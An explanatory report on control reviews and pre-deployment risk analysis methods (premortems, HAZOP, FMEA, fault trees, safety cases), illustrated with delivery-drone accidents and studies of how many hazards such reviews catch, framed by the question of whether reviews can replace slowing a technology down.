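# Control reviews and pre-deployment risk analysis: what they can foresee about new technologies, and whether they can replace a slowdown

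## What is a control review, and what is it meant to find out?

A control review checks whether a project's safeguards fit its risks, are in place and work. Engineers, regulators and auditors often pair it with a risk analysis, in which they look for what could go wrong and judge how bad it would be. Organisations do one or both before they open a chemical plant, launch a spacecraft, sell a drug or release an AI model, hoping to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. People disagree about whether a careful enough review makes it safe to develop a new technology at full speed, or whether some dangers will be discovered only if developers go slower. The answer depends partly on how much these reviews can find.

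### Hazard, risk, control and residual risk

A company that delivered parcels by drone over a city would be flying machines of several kilograms above busy streets. Each drone would be a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm. The word also covers ordinary things. *Five steps to risk assessment*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, lists an open drawer as an example. A hazard exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a batch of batteries has a manufacturing fault, the fault is a hazard from the day the batteries leave the factory.

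Risk accounts for how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, uses a wet floor to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The wet floor is the hazard. Blocking it off lowers the risk by making a fall less likely, while mopping up the water removes both the hazard and the risk. A drone likewise poses little risk over an empty field but much more over a crowded street market.

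The barrier around the wet floor is a control, which is a rule, device, check or other safeguard meant to prevent or limit harm. The drone company might fit each aircraft with a parachute, forbid flights over playgrounds during school breaks, and have a technician test the batteries every morning. Some risk will remain, because the company can't remove the hazard, as mopping the floor does, without grounding its drones. For instance, a parachute needs height to open, so a drone that loses power just above the rooftops may hit the street first. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called residual risk. Auditors contrast it with "inherent risk", which the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines as the risk present before management has taken any action.

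### The three questions auditors ask

Auditors check three things about every control: whether it is well designed for the risk, whether someone has put it in place, and whether it keeps working over time. A parachute on an aircraft's parts list, for example, may be too small for the aircraft, may never have been installed, or may have been soaking in its pouch for months.

*Internal Controls* (2020), a guide for Canada's state auditors from the Office of the Auditor General, defines a control's design, implementation and operation. The design is how the control is supposed to work, and it is suitable if a control working that way could prevent the harm, or detect and correct it. A control is implemented if it is present and functions in one instance, at one point in time. It is operating if it keeps functioning. Auditors assess design first, because there is little point in checking whether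 a control is in place if it could not have helped anyway.

To judge a control's design, the Canadian guide has auditors ask whether the control covers everything it should and acts soon enough, whether the person checking is independent of the work being checked, whether the information used is reliable, and whether anybody acts on the findings. One serious flaw can be enough to make an otherwise sound control fail. For example, the drone company's morning battery test could be accurate and on time but still fail as a control if the technician who runs it reports to the manager whose bonus depends on the number of flights.

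To find out whether a control is in place, auditors do a walkthrough, in which they follow a single case from beginning to end and compare what people do with the written procedure. Here, they would follow one parcel from the warehouse shelf to the customer's garden. A walkthrough only shows how the control worked on one day, so auditors need records or tests that span a period to find out whether it keeps working. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, and mandatory for federal agencies from fiscal year 2026, requires managers to establish whether people applied the control at the times that mattered, how consistently, by what means, and whether they did so as designed. If the company changed its battery test halfway through the year, GAO would have it evaluate the old and new tests separately.

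A control can fail in its design or in its operation. INTOSAI, the international body of state audit offices, counts it as a design failure when a control is missing or would not achieve its aim even if everyone followed it perfectly. A control fails in operation when, for example, the person in charge lacks the competence or authority to do the job, such as a safety officer who can see that the wind is too strong but has no power to ground the fleet. According to INTOSAI, a good result gives assurance that errors are down to an acceptable level but does not guarantee that there are none.

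*A brief guide to assessing risks and controls*, which the accountants' association ACCA wrote for internal auditors, suggests listing the controls a department should be expected to have before looking at the ones it has. Auditors who start from the existing controls tend to find them reasonable, and gaps are hard to notice in a list someone else drew up.

### How risk analysis and control review fit together

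Answering any of these three questions requires already knowing which risks the controls are for. A pre-deployment risk analysis is meant to identify those risks. It is a structured search for possible harms, with a judgement of their size, made before a technology goes into use. Deployment means putting the technology to use, whether inside the organisation that developed it (internal deployment) or outside it (release). Search methods range from guided brainstorming to diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of small failures.

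Drone operators in the European Union already work through an analysis of this kind. The current version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. It applies to a middle category of flights, too risky to go ahead without individual permission but not risky enough to need the full certification that airliners need. The operator first describes the planned flights, then works out a ground risk class from 1 to 10 using the drone's size, its top speed and the density of the population below. The operator may then lower the class by claiming credit for controls that make a death less likely after a loss of control. If the class is still above 7, the method does not cover the operation. The operator also rates the risk of collision with crewed aircraft, before and after controls. The two results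 together set a level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the operator must show that it meets 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, human error and bad operating conditions.

The whole procedure is designed to meet a numerical target. For people on the ground, EASA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours, so that drones endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

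The European method covers both halves of a review, first identifying what could go wrong and then checking whether anything would stop it. Internal auditors often combine the two in a single table called the risk and control matrix. According to the IIA's *Standard 2130*, the matrix helps an auditor list and rate the risks, identify the main controls against each one, judge the design of those controls, and test the ones that are adequately designed. One row for the drone company might contain "battery fails over a street", ratings of its likelihood and harm, the parachute and the morning test as controls, and the results of a hundred trial drops.

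The weakness of this arrangement is that a hazard nobody thought of has no row in the matrix, so nobody designs a control for it and the control reviewer has nothing to test. A project can pass every check and still be dangerous because a hazard was left off the list. New technology makes this problem worse, and GAO warns in its standards that emerging technologies can add complexity and so make risks harder to identify.

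### An audit term in a wider use

"Control review" is an audit term, but this report uses it more broadly to include reviews of new technologies, whoever carries them out. "Review" alone means a control review, a pre-deployment risk analysis, or both. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used the much narrower audit sense in its mid-1980s *Circular A-123 Internal Control Systems*, which defined an "internal control review" as a detailed examination of an agency's system of controls and paired it with a "risk assessment". The risks in question were waste, loss, unauthorised use and misappropriation. The circular is still in force in a much revised form, and OMB (2026) makes managers responsible for evaluating their controls every year.

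One problem with applying audit methods to new technologies is that they can leave out harm to people outside the organisation. The Institute of Internal Auditors defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are those of the organisation under audit. The analysis includes the risk to a pedestrian under an aircraft's flight path only if the company, or a law that binds it, has made her safety one of its objectives.

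Auditors also don't judge the purpose of a project. The 1980s circular excluded "determination of program need" from internal control, along with rulemaking and other policy decisions. An auditor using that definition could report that the drone company has its flights well under control, but would have no reason to ask whether the city wants them or how fast the service should grow. People who propose reviews as an alternative to slowing a technology down are asking for more than the audit version was designed to provide.

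### Three kinds of consequence

What reviewers can foresee depends heavily on the kind of consequence they are looking for. Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, had three kinds of consequence within a few months in 2026.

Some consequences are failures of the project itself, where the service doesn't do what it promised and the harm falls mainly on the company and its customers. In September 2026, the Houston radio station KTRH reported that a Richmond resident's first drone delivery had ended up in her swimming pool (*Delivery Mishaps and Noise Complaints are Mounting Over Amazon's Drone Delivery Service*). The developer has a strong incentive to look for such failures, and trial deliveries will expose many of them.

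Technology can also harm others when it works badly. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that a Prime Air drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit in November, and that federal regulators opened an investigation. Safety engineering is mostly about such accidents, and the European ground-risk calculation is an attempt to predict the deadliest of them. Even for these accidents, the choice of what to count matters. EASA counts deaths and leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, because countries differ in how seriously they treat it.

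The remaining consequences are changes in society when the technology works well and spreads. In September, residents of Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, protested about constant noise and low flights from Amazon delivery drones, and about a lack of action by regulators (Rowe, 2026, *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*). *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas* (Schlosser, 2026) linked the dispute to the service's expansion from a large Amazon warehouse nearby. In Michigan the argument had already widened to privacy and who controls the skies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Drones bring packages, plus noise and privacy concerns in Michigan* (2026). Noise is a mild and fairly predictable example. The complaints don't prove that anyone overlooked it, since a company or a regulator can foresee a nuisance and decide to accept it. It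 would be harder to predict what happens to corner shops, couriers' wages or people's habits once delivery takes ten minutes everywhere.

The European risk analysis would have identified little of this because EASA deliberately limited its scope. The method excludes privacy, security, environmental protection and harms that build up slowly, though EASA notes that national authorities may separately consider matters such as disruption of a community. The current edition also leaves collisions between two drones to a future edition.

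The target also doesn't account for scale, because it is a rate. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying eight hours a day, flies about 290,000 hours a year. At the target rate, it would kill someone on the ground about once every three and a half years. A fleet of 10,000 drones would kill about 29 people a year at the same rate. Even if every operator met the standard, total deaths would grow with the number of drones flying.

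### The stages of a technology, and where reviews fall

A technology that succeeds passes through six stages, though they can overlap. The evidence open to a reviewer changes from one to the next.

| Stage | The drone company | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers draw the aircraft and plan routes | Drawings, calculations, experience with similar machines |
| Prototype | A few drones fly at a test range | Test flights |
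| Internal use | Drones carry goods between the company's own warehouses | Routine operation, with trained staff at both ends |
| Release | Customers in one district order deliveries | Accidents and complaints among people who never agreed to take part |
| Spread | Rival firms join in and flights cover the city | Combined effects of many operators |
| Entrenchment | Pharmacies have sold their vans and new flats come with landing pads | Most of the effects, at a time when change is slow and costly |

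A technology is entrenched when so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This can happen without anyone choosing it, through many separate, reasonable decisions to rely on something that works.

Most reviews happen between prototype and release, because that is when someone has to give permission. The European analysis accompanies an application to operate, and the 1980s circular told agencies to assess the risks of new programmes while planning to implement them. Before launch, a reviewer can judge whether a control is well designed and check that it is in place, but test flights give only partial evidence of whether it will keep working over months of ordinary use. The social effects take even longer to appear, and by the time they are clear the technology may be hard to change. This problem is known as the dilemma of control.

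Some reviews come later, such as agencies' yearly evaluations and investigations after accidents, but use of the technology can keep growing while they take place. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that delivery firms were expanding ahead of a new federal drone rule while two federal agencies investigated the Michigan crash.

A slowdown is an alternative or a supplement to a control review. It is any deliberate reduction in the pace of development, and a pause is a slowdown that stops development for a time. The drone company would be slowing down if it flew its first model in one district for two years before starting work on a larger and faster one, and pausing if it stopped all development for six months. A delay caused by a shortage of motors is neither, because nobody chose it. A review can also delay a project by months if a regulator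 demands more evidence, but it is meant to end in a judgement on the project as it stands. A slowdown leaves time for things to happen outside the review, such as faults appearing in the older model or a city council writing rules on noise.

Three questions remain: how organisations carry out reviews, what reviews can foresee and what they miss, and whether a good review can replace a slowdown, either for technology in general or for AI, where the debate was under way in late 2026. If a review can find nearly everything that matters, a slowdown mostly postpones the technology's benefits. The case for going slower is stronger if important harms appear only through use, or if people need time to build controls for harms that a review has already found.

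## How does an organisation search a project for weaknesses?

A careful organisation uses several methods, because each is good at finding a different kind of weakness. *Hazard identification* (2024) is a guide for oil, gas and geothermal operators from the regulator WorkSafe Western Australia. It suggests studying people's tasks when human error is the main worry, how single parts fail when control equipment matters most, and combinations of failures when an accident would need several things to go wrong.

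Suppose the drone company is about to start deliveries in its first district. Its aircraft carries two batteries, a laser sensor that measures height, and a parachute on a rope in case the power fails. The aircraft and its numbers are imaginary, but real delivery drones have crashed with some of the faults its engineers will look for.

### The premortem

The simplest method is a premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and writes down why. It takes about half a day and needs little more than paper. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argued that many projects fail because people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning. Once the leader has told everyone to assume the project failed, naming a weakness no longer looks disloyal.

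EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, describes the procedure in detail in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. First, the drone company's project manager would describe the plan up to and including the first months of deliveries. A facilitator then announces that the service has collapsed, leading to lawsuits, dismissals and former colleagues avoiding each other's eyes in the street. Everyone spends up to 20 minutes silently writing down what went wrong. When fewer than a fifth of them are still writing, the facilitator goes round the table and takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out. The group then talks freely to work out a remedy for each reason. To pick out the worst problems, each person can stick three paper notes on the ones that worry them most.

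People write their reasons in silence because in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people set the direction and the rest follow, or the group starts solving the first problem anyone mentions. They share one reason at a time because a manager who read out a whole list might leave the others with nothing to add. At the drone company, a mechanic might write that both batteries had been charged on the same faulty charger, while the person who deals with the city might write that residents hated the noise and the council withdrew its permission.

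Often someone in the room already knows about a weakness. In one of Klein's examples, a man sat silently through a long kickoff meeting for a military planning tool until the premortem, when he pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

The *Premortem Canvas* (2018) from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, replaces the silent writing with a group discussion around prompts such as "Who is glad we failed?" The prompts are good, but without the silent writing, the most vocal people can dominate. Either version produces a list of whatever occurred to people during the session, and nobody can tell from the list which parts of the aircraft they never thought about.

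### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is much more systematic. A team goes through the design one piece at a time and applies the same short list of guide words to each piece. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants and, as Rausand (2005) notes, later extended it to complex operations and software. The guide words in the University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* are "no", "less", "more", "part of", "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". The team combines a guide word with something measurable, such as flow or temperature, to describe a deviation from the intended design, such as "no flow".

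The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight, including people who designed the plant and people who will run it, with a chair who is independent of the operator. The designer explains what one pipe is for and how it should behave. The chair then takes the team through the guide words. For each deviation, the team looks for a believable cause, works out the consequence, and checks whether existing safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the secretary records the problem and who has to solve it. The team doesn't try to solve it on the spot, because the meeting is for finding problems and one hard problem could take up the whole afternoon.

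A drone has no pipes to speak of, but the team can treat a signal in the same way. Here are four guide words applied to the height reading that the laser sensor sends to the flight software during landing:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No reading arrives | Loose connector | Software cannot time the landing | Drone hovers and alerts its operator |
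| More | Reading is higher than the true height | Wrong calibration | Drone hits the ground too fast | Calibration check each morning |
| Less | Reading is lower than the true height | Rain scatters the laser beam | Software registers a landing and stops the propellers in mid-air | None: an engineer must propose one |
| As well as | Reading includes an object under the drone | A dog runs across the landing pad | Drone comes down on the dog | Downward camera |

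The "less" row resembles a real accident. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2024 an Amazon drone returning to its pad at a test range in Oregon cut power to all six propellers while still 66 metres up. According to federal investigators' documents, a software update had made the drone's laser sensors more prone to error in rain, and when they gave false readings in light rain, the software responded as if the drone had landed.

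Amazon's previous model also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground, and its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. People familiar with the programme told reporters that the prongs might have prevented the crash. Amazon called that misleading, and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and the new drone was safer than its predecessors. It's unclear why Amazon dropped the prongs. Still, the case shows why the New South Wales Department of Planning wants teams to record every safeguard, even where they decide no action is needed. An engineer who wants to save weight years later can then look up what a part was for.

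HAZOP is good at covering a whole design, including the dull parts. It is also slow, and the department advises keeping sessions to half a day because people get bored. Filling in the "cause" column still takes imagination. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) found this to be one of the lasting difficulties with both HAZOP and the next method, FMEA.

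### FMEA

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the rest. Many teams then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. The detection scale is easy to misread because a 10 means the company has almost no chance of catching the fault before it does harm.

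| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | Stops supplying power in flight | Battery B takes over and the drone lands at once | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Parachute rope | Snaps as the parachute opens | Drone falls at full speed | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The rope fails less often than the battery, but it gets the higher score because its failure could kill someone and damage is hard to spot inside the container. If technicians began pulling on every rope with a known force before flight, the rope's detection rating might drop from 8 to 3 and its score to 60. The two rows would then tie, although only the rope's row involves a drone falling on somebody, so it's unwise to look at the score alone.

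FMEA is good at finding single parts whose failure would bring down the aircraft but, as the New South Wales Department of Planning points out, poor at finding combinations of failures. For example, an engineer writes under battery A that battery B takes over, and under battery B that battery A takes over. Both entries are true, but the table has no row for a flight on which both batteries fail. Teams also don't usually include separate rows for the people who operate the equipment.

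### Fault trees and common-cause failure

A fault tree is a diagram for finding such combinations. The analyst picks one accident, puts it at the top, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. For the drone company, the top event might be "all motors lose power in flight".

In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) tell analysts to trace a failure back one immediate cause at a time. An engineer who jumps from "the motors get no power" straight to "both batteries are dead" will miss the circuit board between them, which could receive current and fail to pass it on. The engineer should first write "no current leaves the board", then draw an OR gate below it with two branches, "the board has failed" and "no current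 reaches the board". The second branch leads to an AND gate that joins "battery A is dead" and "battery B is dead".

Once the tree is drawn, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident. Suppose each battery fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, meaning that one battery failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, the chance of both failing on the same flight is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

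Suppose that 5% of battery failures come from something that disables both batteries at once, such as the mechanic's faulty charger. Those failures will happen on 0.05 × 1/1,000 of flights, or 5 in 100,000. The other 95% of failures still have to coincide by chance, which adds a little under one in a million (0.00095 × 0.00095). The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, some fifty times the first figure. A company making 1,000 flights a day would expect to lose both batteries on one drone about every three weeks, rather than once in nearly three years as the first calculation implied.

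Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more parts fail at or near the same time for the same reason. Stamatelatos and colleagues list design flaws, installation mistakes, maintenance mistakes and harsh surroundings among the usual causes. In their example, three parts each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If only 1% of those failures have a common cause, the chance of losing all three rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

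A second battery still makes the drone about twenty times less likely to lose all battery power. But a third identical battery would lower the chance only from about 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000, if the common causes disable all three. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, twice the share assumed here, and concludes that having more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Jones recommends using parts that differ in technology and manufacturer and keeping them physically apart. The drone company could buy its two batteries from different makers and charge them in different rooms.

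Even professional investigators sometimes leave common causes out of their calculations. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390*, on a drone crash in Zurich, compares aircraft with four and six propellers. In the board's simplified calculation, each motor fails about once in 1,600 hours. A drone with four propellers crashes if it loses one motor, which happens about once in 400 hours, while a drone with six has to lose two, which happens about once in 85,000 hours. The board calculated the second figure as if motors failed independently. If a tenth of motor failures had a common cause, the proportion Jones gives as typical, the drone with six propellers would crash about once in 14,000 hours, which is still much less often than once in 400.

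A common cause can also affect several machines in a fleet. Four minutes after the first Amazon drone fell in Oregon, a second one, running the same software and flying in the same rain, shut off its propellers 56 metres above the taxiway.

Each fault tree covers only one accident, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it includes only the faults an analyst considers realistic. Analysts generally leave out cases in which a person actively does the wrong thing, because nobody can list every such action. The calculated probability can also be unwelcome. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. This discouraged NASA, which relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

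### The control walk-through

The auditors' walkthrough can follow an emergency as well as an ordinary parcel, and an emergency reveals more because it tests whether each safeguard works at the right moment. The drone company could fly an aircraft at its test range, cut the power at 60 metres, and check whether the software detects the power loss, the motors stop, the parachute comes out, the rope holds, and a siren warns the people below.

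On 9 May 2019, a drone went through much the same sequence over Zurich. It belonged to the American firm Matternet, which carried medical samples for Swiss Post, and was flying back empty to a hospital. According to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board, the drone began to vibrate about a minute after take-off. It had three motion sensors, but its software could compare only two at a time. When those two disagreed, the software could not determine which was wrong, so it triggered the emergency system. The motors stopped and the parachute came out as designed, but the rope snapped where it ran over a sharp edge on the drone's frame. The drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where a playgroup was meeting. Nobody was hurt, but two kindergarten teachers and the children, about 50 metres away, heard no warning signal.

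The human safeguard had failed too. A flight director was monitoring the drone and could order it to land, hover or turn back, but the data on the screen didn't show the vibrations.

A reviewer who checked only that the parachute came out would have passed this system. A real emergency in January might have encouraged such a limited check. A short circuit cut the satellite navigation of a largely identical drone, which came down under its parachute, and Swiss Post said that the safety mechanisms had worked flawlessly. But one good landing didn't show that the rope would hold every time. An international standard published in September 2018 already required designers to keep parachute lines away from sharp edges, so a reviewer with a copy would have had reason to check the frame for them.

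### The safety case

The drone company now has a wall of paper notes, two long tables, a fault tree and some test results. It still has to explain why these show that the service is safe enough. It can do this in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. WorkSafe Western Australia requires oil, gas and geothermal operators to submit their safety cases to the regulator for acceptance.

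A company starts a safety case with a claim, such as "a drone that loses power over a street will not kill anyone it lands on". It then breaks the argument for that claim into steps that a critic can challenge separately. The company might argue that a loss of power always releases the parachute, that the parachute slows the drone to 5 metres per second, and that a person can survive being hit at that speed. It has to give evidence for each step.

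A hundred successful trial drops would be strong evidence for the first two steps but no evidence for the third. In the Zurich drone's case, the third step was weak. According to Matternet, its drone could hit the ground with up to 156 joules of energy even under an open parachute. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board noted that many official bodies use 80 joules as the limit for fatal injuries. A sound rope would have made the drone much less dangerous, but the claim would still have been false. A safety case is good at exposing this sort of gap, where all the evidence is correct but doesn't establish the conclusion.

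The European drone assessment produces something similar. In *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), JARUS, the group of aviation authorities that developed the method, says the aim is enough confidence that a particular operation can be safe. Operators don't have to build the whole argument themselves, because the method supplies part of it. Under *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, assumes that an application using the British version of the method meets the safety target. The CAA is still working with JARUS to check some of the underlying assumptions.

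### The gate review

At a gate review, someone outside the project team looks at the findings and decides whether the project goes ahead, goes back for repairs or stops. The drone company might agree in advance that no drone flies over a street until the rope has held in a hundred drops and every problem found in the HAZOP that could make a drone fall on someone has a tested solution. If the rope breaks on drop 73, the reviewer sends the project back, names who must fix the rope, and sets a date for another review. It helps to write the conditions down early, because after two years of work a team may be tempted to accept 99 successful drops out of 100.

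The reviewer comes from outside for much the same reason. Klein describes the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are too invested in a project to judge it calmly. In European drone approvals, EASA (2023) distinguishes the applicant from the body that assesses the evidence and the authority that grants permission, although the authority may assess the evidence itself.

GearBrain's *Drone delivery service grounded after crash close to playing children* reports that after the Zurich crash, Swiss Post asked its supplier, Matternet, for three changes before flights could resume: metal braiding on the parachute ropes, two ropes instead of one, and a louder whistle. The braiding is probably the most important, because a second plain rope over the same sharp edge could fail in the same way.

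One review is rarely enough for a large project. In New South Wales, the Department of Planning has developers of hazardous plants submit a preliminary hazard analysis before it approves a site, carry out the HAZOP during detailed design, study the safety of construction, and bring in independent auditors once the plant is running. Failing an early review costs little because the company can still change the design on paper. Reviewers have more to inspect at later stages, but stopping the project then costs far more.

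### What the description leaves out

All these methods start from a description of the system and how people will use it. The HAZOP team works from diagrams, the premortem team from a briefing, and the gate reviewer from whatever is in the file. *SORA risk assessment*, from Finland's transport regulator Traficom, calls the description of the planned operation the foundation for the rest of a drone assessment. Even careful reviewers don't examine what the description leaves out.

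Some omissions come from haste. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that HAZOP teams often take their list of measurements from a standard checklist without thinking through what each part is for, and so probably miss accidents. Other omissions appear later, when the system changes but nobody updates its description. A team that had studied Amazon's laser sensor before the software update, for example, would have analysed a sensor that coped better with rain than the updated one.

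A project's surroundings also change. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* recounts how an Amazon drone hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a second drone struck the same crane while its operator was investigating the first impact. Whatever Amazon's own analysis covered, a route description can't include a crane that a builder puts up months later.

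The premortem is the method least limited by the description it starts from, because participants can write down anything. EFCOG suggests inviting a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. But people still tend to answer the question they are given. If the briefing covers one aircraft on one route, the company's engineers could spend weeks discussing the aircraft's batteries and ropes and never discuss what happens when four rival fleets use the same street.

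## How many of the existing weaknesses do reviews find?

In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people who imagined that an event had definitely happened listed about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Even so, advocates of the premortem often use the number to claim that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the real reasons for a failure. Klein's article on premortems credits the researchers with finding a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", and EFCOG passed on a similar claim to nuclear contractors.

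If the drone company's engineers list 13 reasons for a crash instead of ten, the extra three might include the rope that is going to snap, or they might just repeat "bad weather" in other words. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, tested the quality of such extra ideas. They had 64 experienced professionals write plans for two small technology companies, once looking ahead and once looking back from an imagined future. People wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking ahead. Two retired planning executives rated every plan on 18 questions. The two kinds of plan didn't differ significantly on any question, and the average score per statement didn't change either.

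This is mildly encouraging, because a longer list of equally good ideas contains more good ones. But the planners were explaining how a company had succeeded, and nobody carried out the plans to see which ideas were right.

### What the premortem experiments measured

Several experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. It was also followed by the largest recovery in confidence once the students had thought of solutions. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a possible security breach.

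Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but it doesn't show that the team has found any weaknesses. An engineer could leave a premortem less confident in the drone without having noticed the sharp edge under the parachute rope.

People can also come up with unhelpful reasons for a failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball results, played fantasy football, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence but made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team examining a machine may do better. But reviewers who blame an imagined failure on outside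 causes have little reason to look for weaknesses in the machine.

Experiments that counted the reasons people gave for why a plan might fail had mixed results. When 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, a premortem and imagining a worst case produced about the same number of reasons, though of different kinds. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more. A premortem may help most when people don't already know the plan well. There is also a little evidence from plans that people carried out. In short field exercises, 52 army cadets working in teams committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after the standard military check of a plan, and took no longer.

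The experiment that comes closest to counting real weaknesses is in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming on a case in which the planners had missed some weaknesses. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a fuse that would set off a torpedo near its target. The torpedo had previously exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

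A panel of senior academics then scored the lists without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the historical case on which the exercise was based.

This is good evidence for choosing a premortem over brainstorming. But the drone company can't use it to estimate how many weaknesses it will miss, because the better of two methods can still overlook most of them.

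### Three quarters of what?

The largest field record of premortems comes from Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. EFCOG examined 39 premortems held there over almost eight years, in which teams listed 1,232 risks, with between 11 and 60 in each list. Project managers later drew up risk registers, the lists they use to track a project's risks. Of the 425 risks in those registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems. Teams found the other 112 later, when they went through each project activity by activity.

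The premortems found 313 of the 425 recorded risks, or about three quarters, but nobody knows how many risks went unrecorded. If the premortems and the later reviews both missed another 200, the premortems found 313 out of 625, or half. The percentage also depends on how hard people looked afterwards. If the teams had skipped the later reviews, the premortems would have accounted for 100% of the risks in the registers, even though they had found no more of them.

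EFCOG found about the same mix of major, moderate and low risks in the later reviews as in the premortems, so the premortems had missed serious risks as well as minor ones. It suggests that the later reviews may have caught these because teams knew more about their projects by then, or because the checklists helped, and it recommends doing both kinds of review. The Savannah River data are much better evidence that premortems are fast than that they are thorough. On average, a project team took about three hours to identify 34 risks and decide how to handle them.

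### Comparing reviews with real accidents

Accident records help with this problem because they contain real weaknesses, whether or not a reviewer had thought of them. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They then judged which causes each of four methods would have identified if a team had applied it to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for operators' errors) and MORT (which looks for failings in management).

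Overall, Suokas and Pyy judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the causes. They would have identified 66% of physical causes, 49% of human ones, and 33% of those in management and the flow of information. The hardest causes to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken diagnoses of what the plant was doing. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management mostly in general terms. For example, an analyst at the drone company might write "poor communication" without realising that the night shift never sees the day shift's repair notes.

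These percentages may be too high, because the two researchers already knew what had caused each accident when they judged what a method would have found. A real HAZOP team has to find the cause before an accident happens, and its members may be tired.

Hospitals have since provided a more direct test. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had staff at two English teaching hospitals carry out FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They compared the results with 22 incidents from the hospitals' records. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the incidents, or 59%.

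Seven of the nine incidents they missed were omitted doses, where the patient didn't get the drug. Omission was the most common failure in the records, and the guide word "no" in a HAZOP would probably have prompted someone to think of it. The other two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, meaning the way the drug enters the body. These two gaps in the teams' lists accounted for 41% of all the incidents. A senior doctor who read the results noticed further gaps, including checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight.

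*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British study of lung cancer treatment, found that a radiotherapy centre's FMEA had anticipated 25 of 38 incidents, or 66%. The samples are small, but the share was between a half and two thirds in all three studies, which covered quite different kinds of work.

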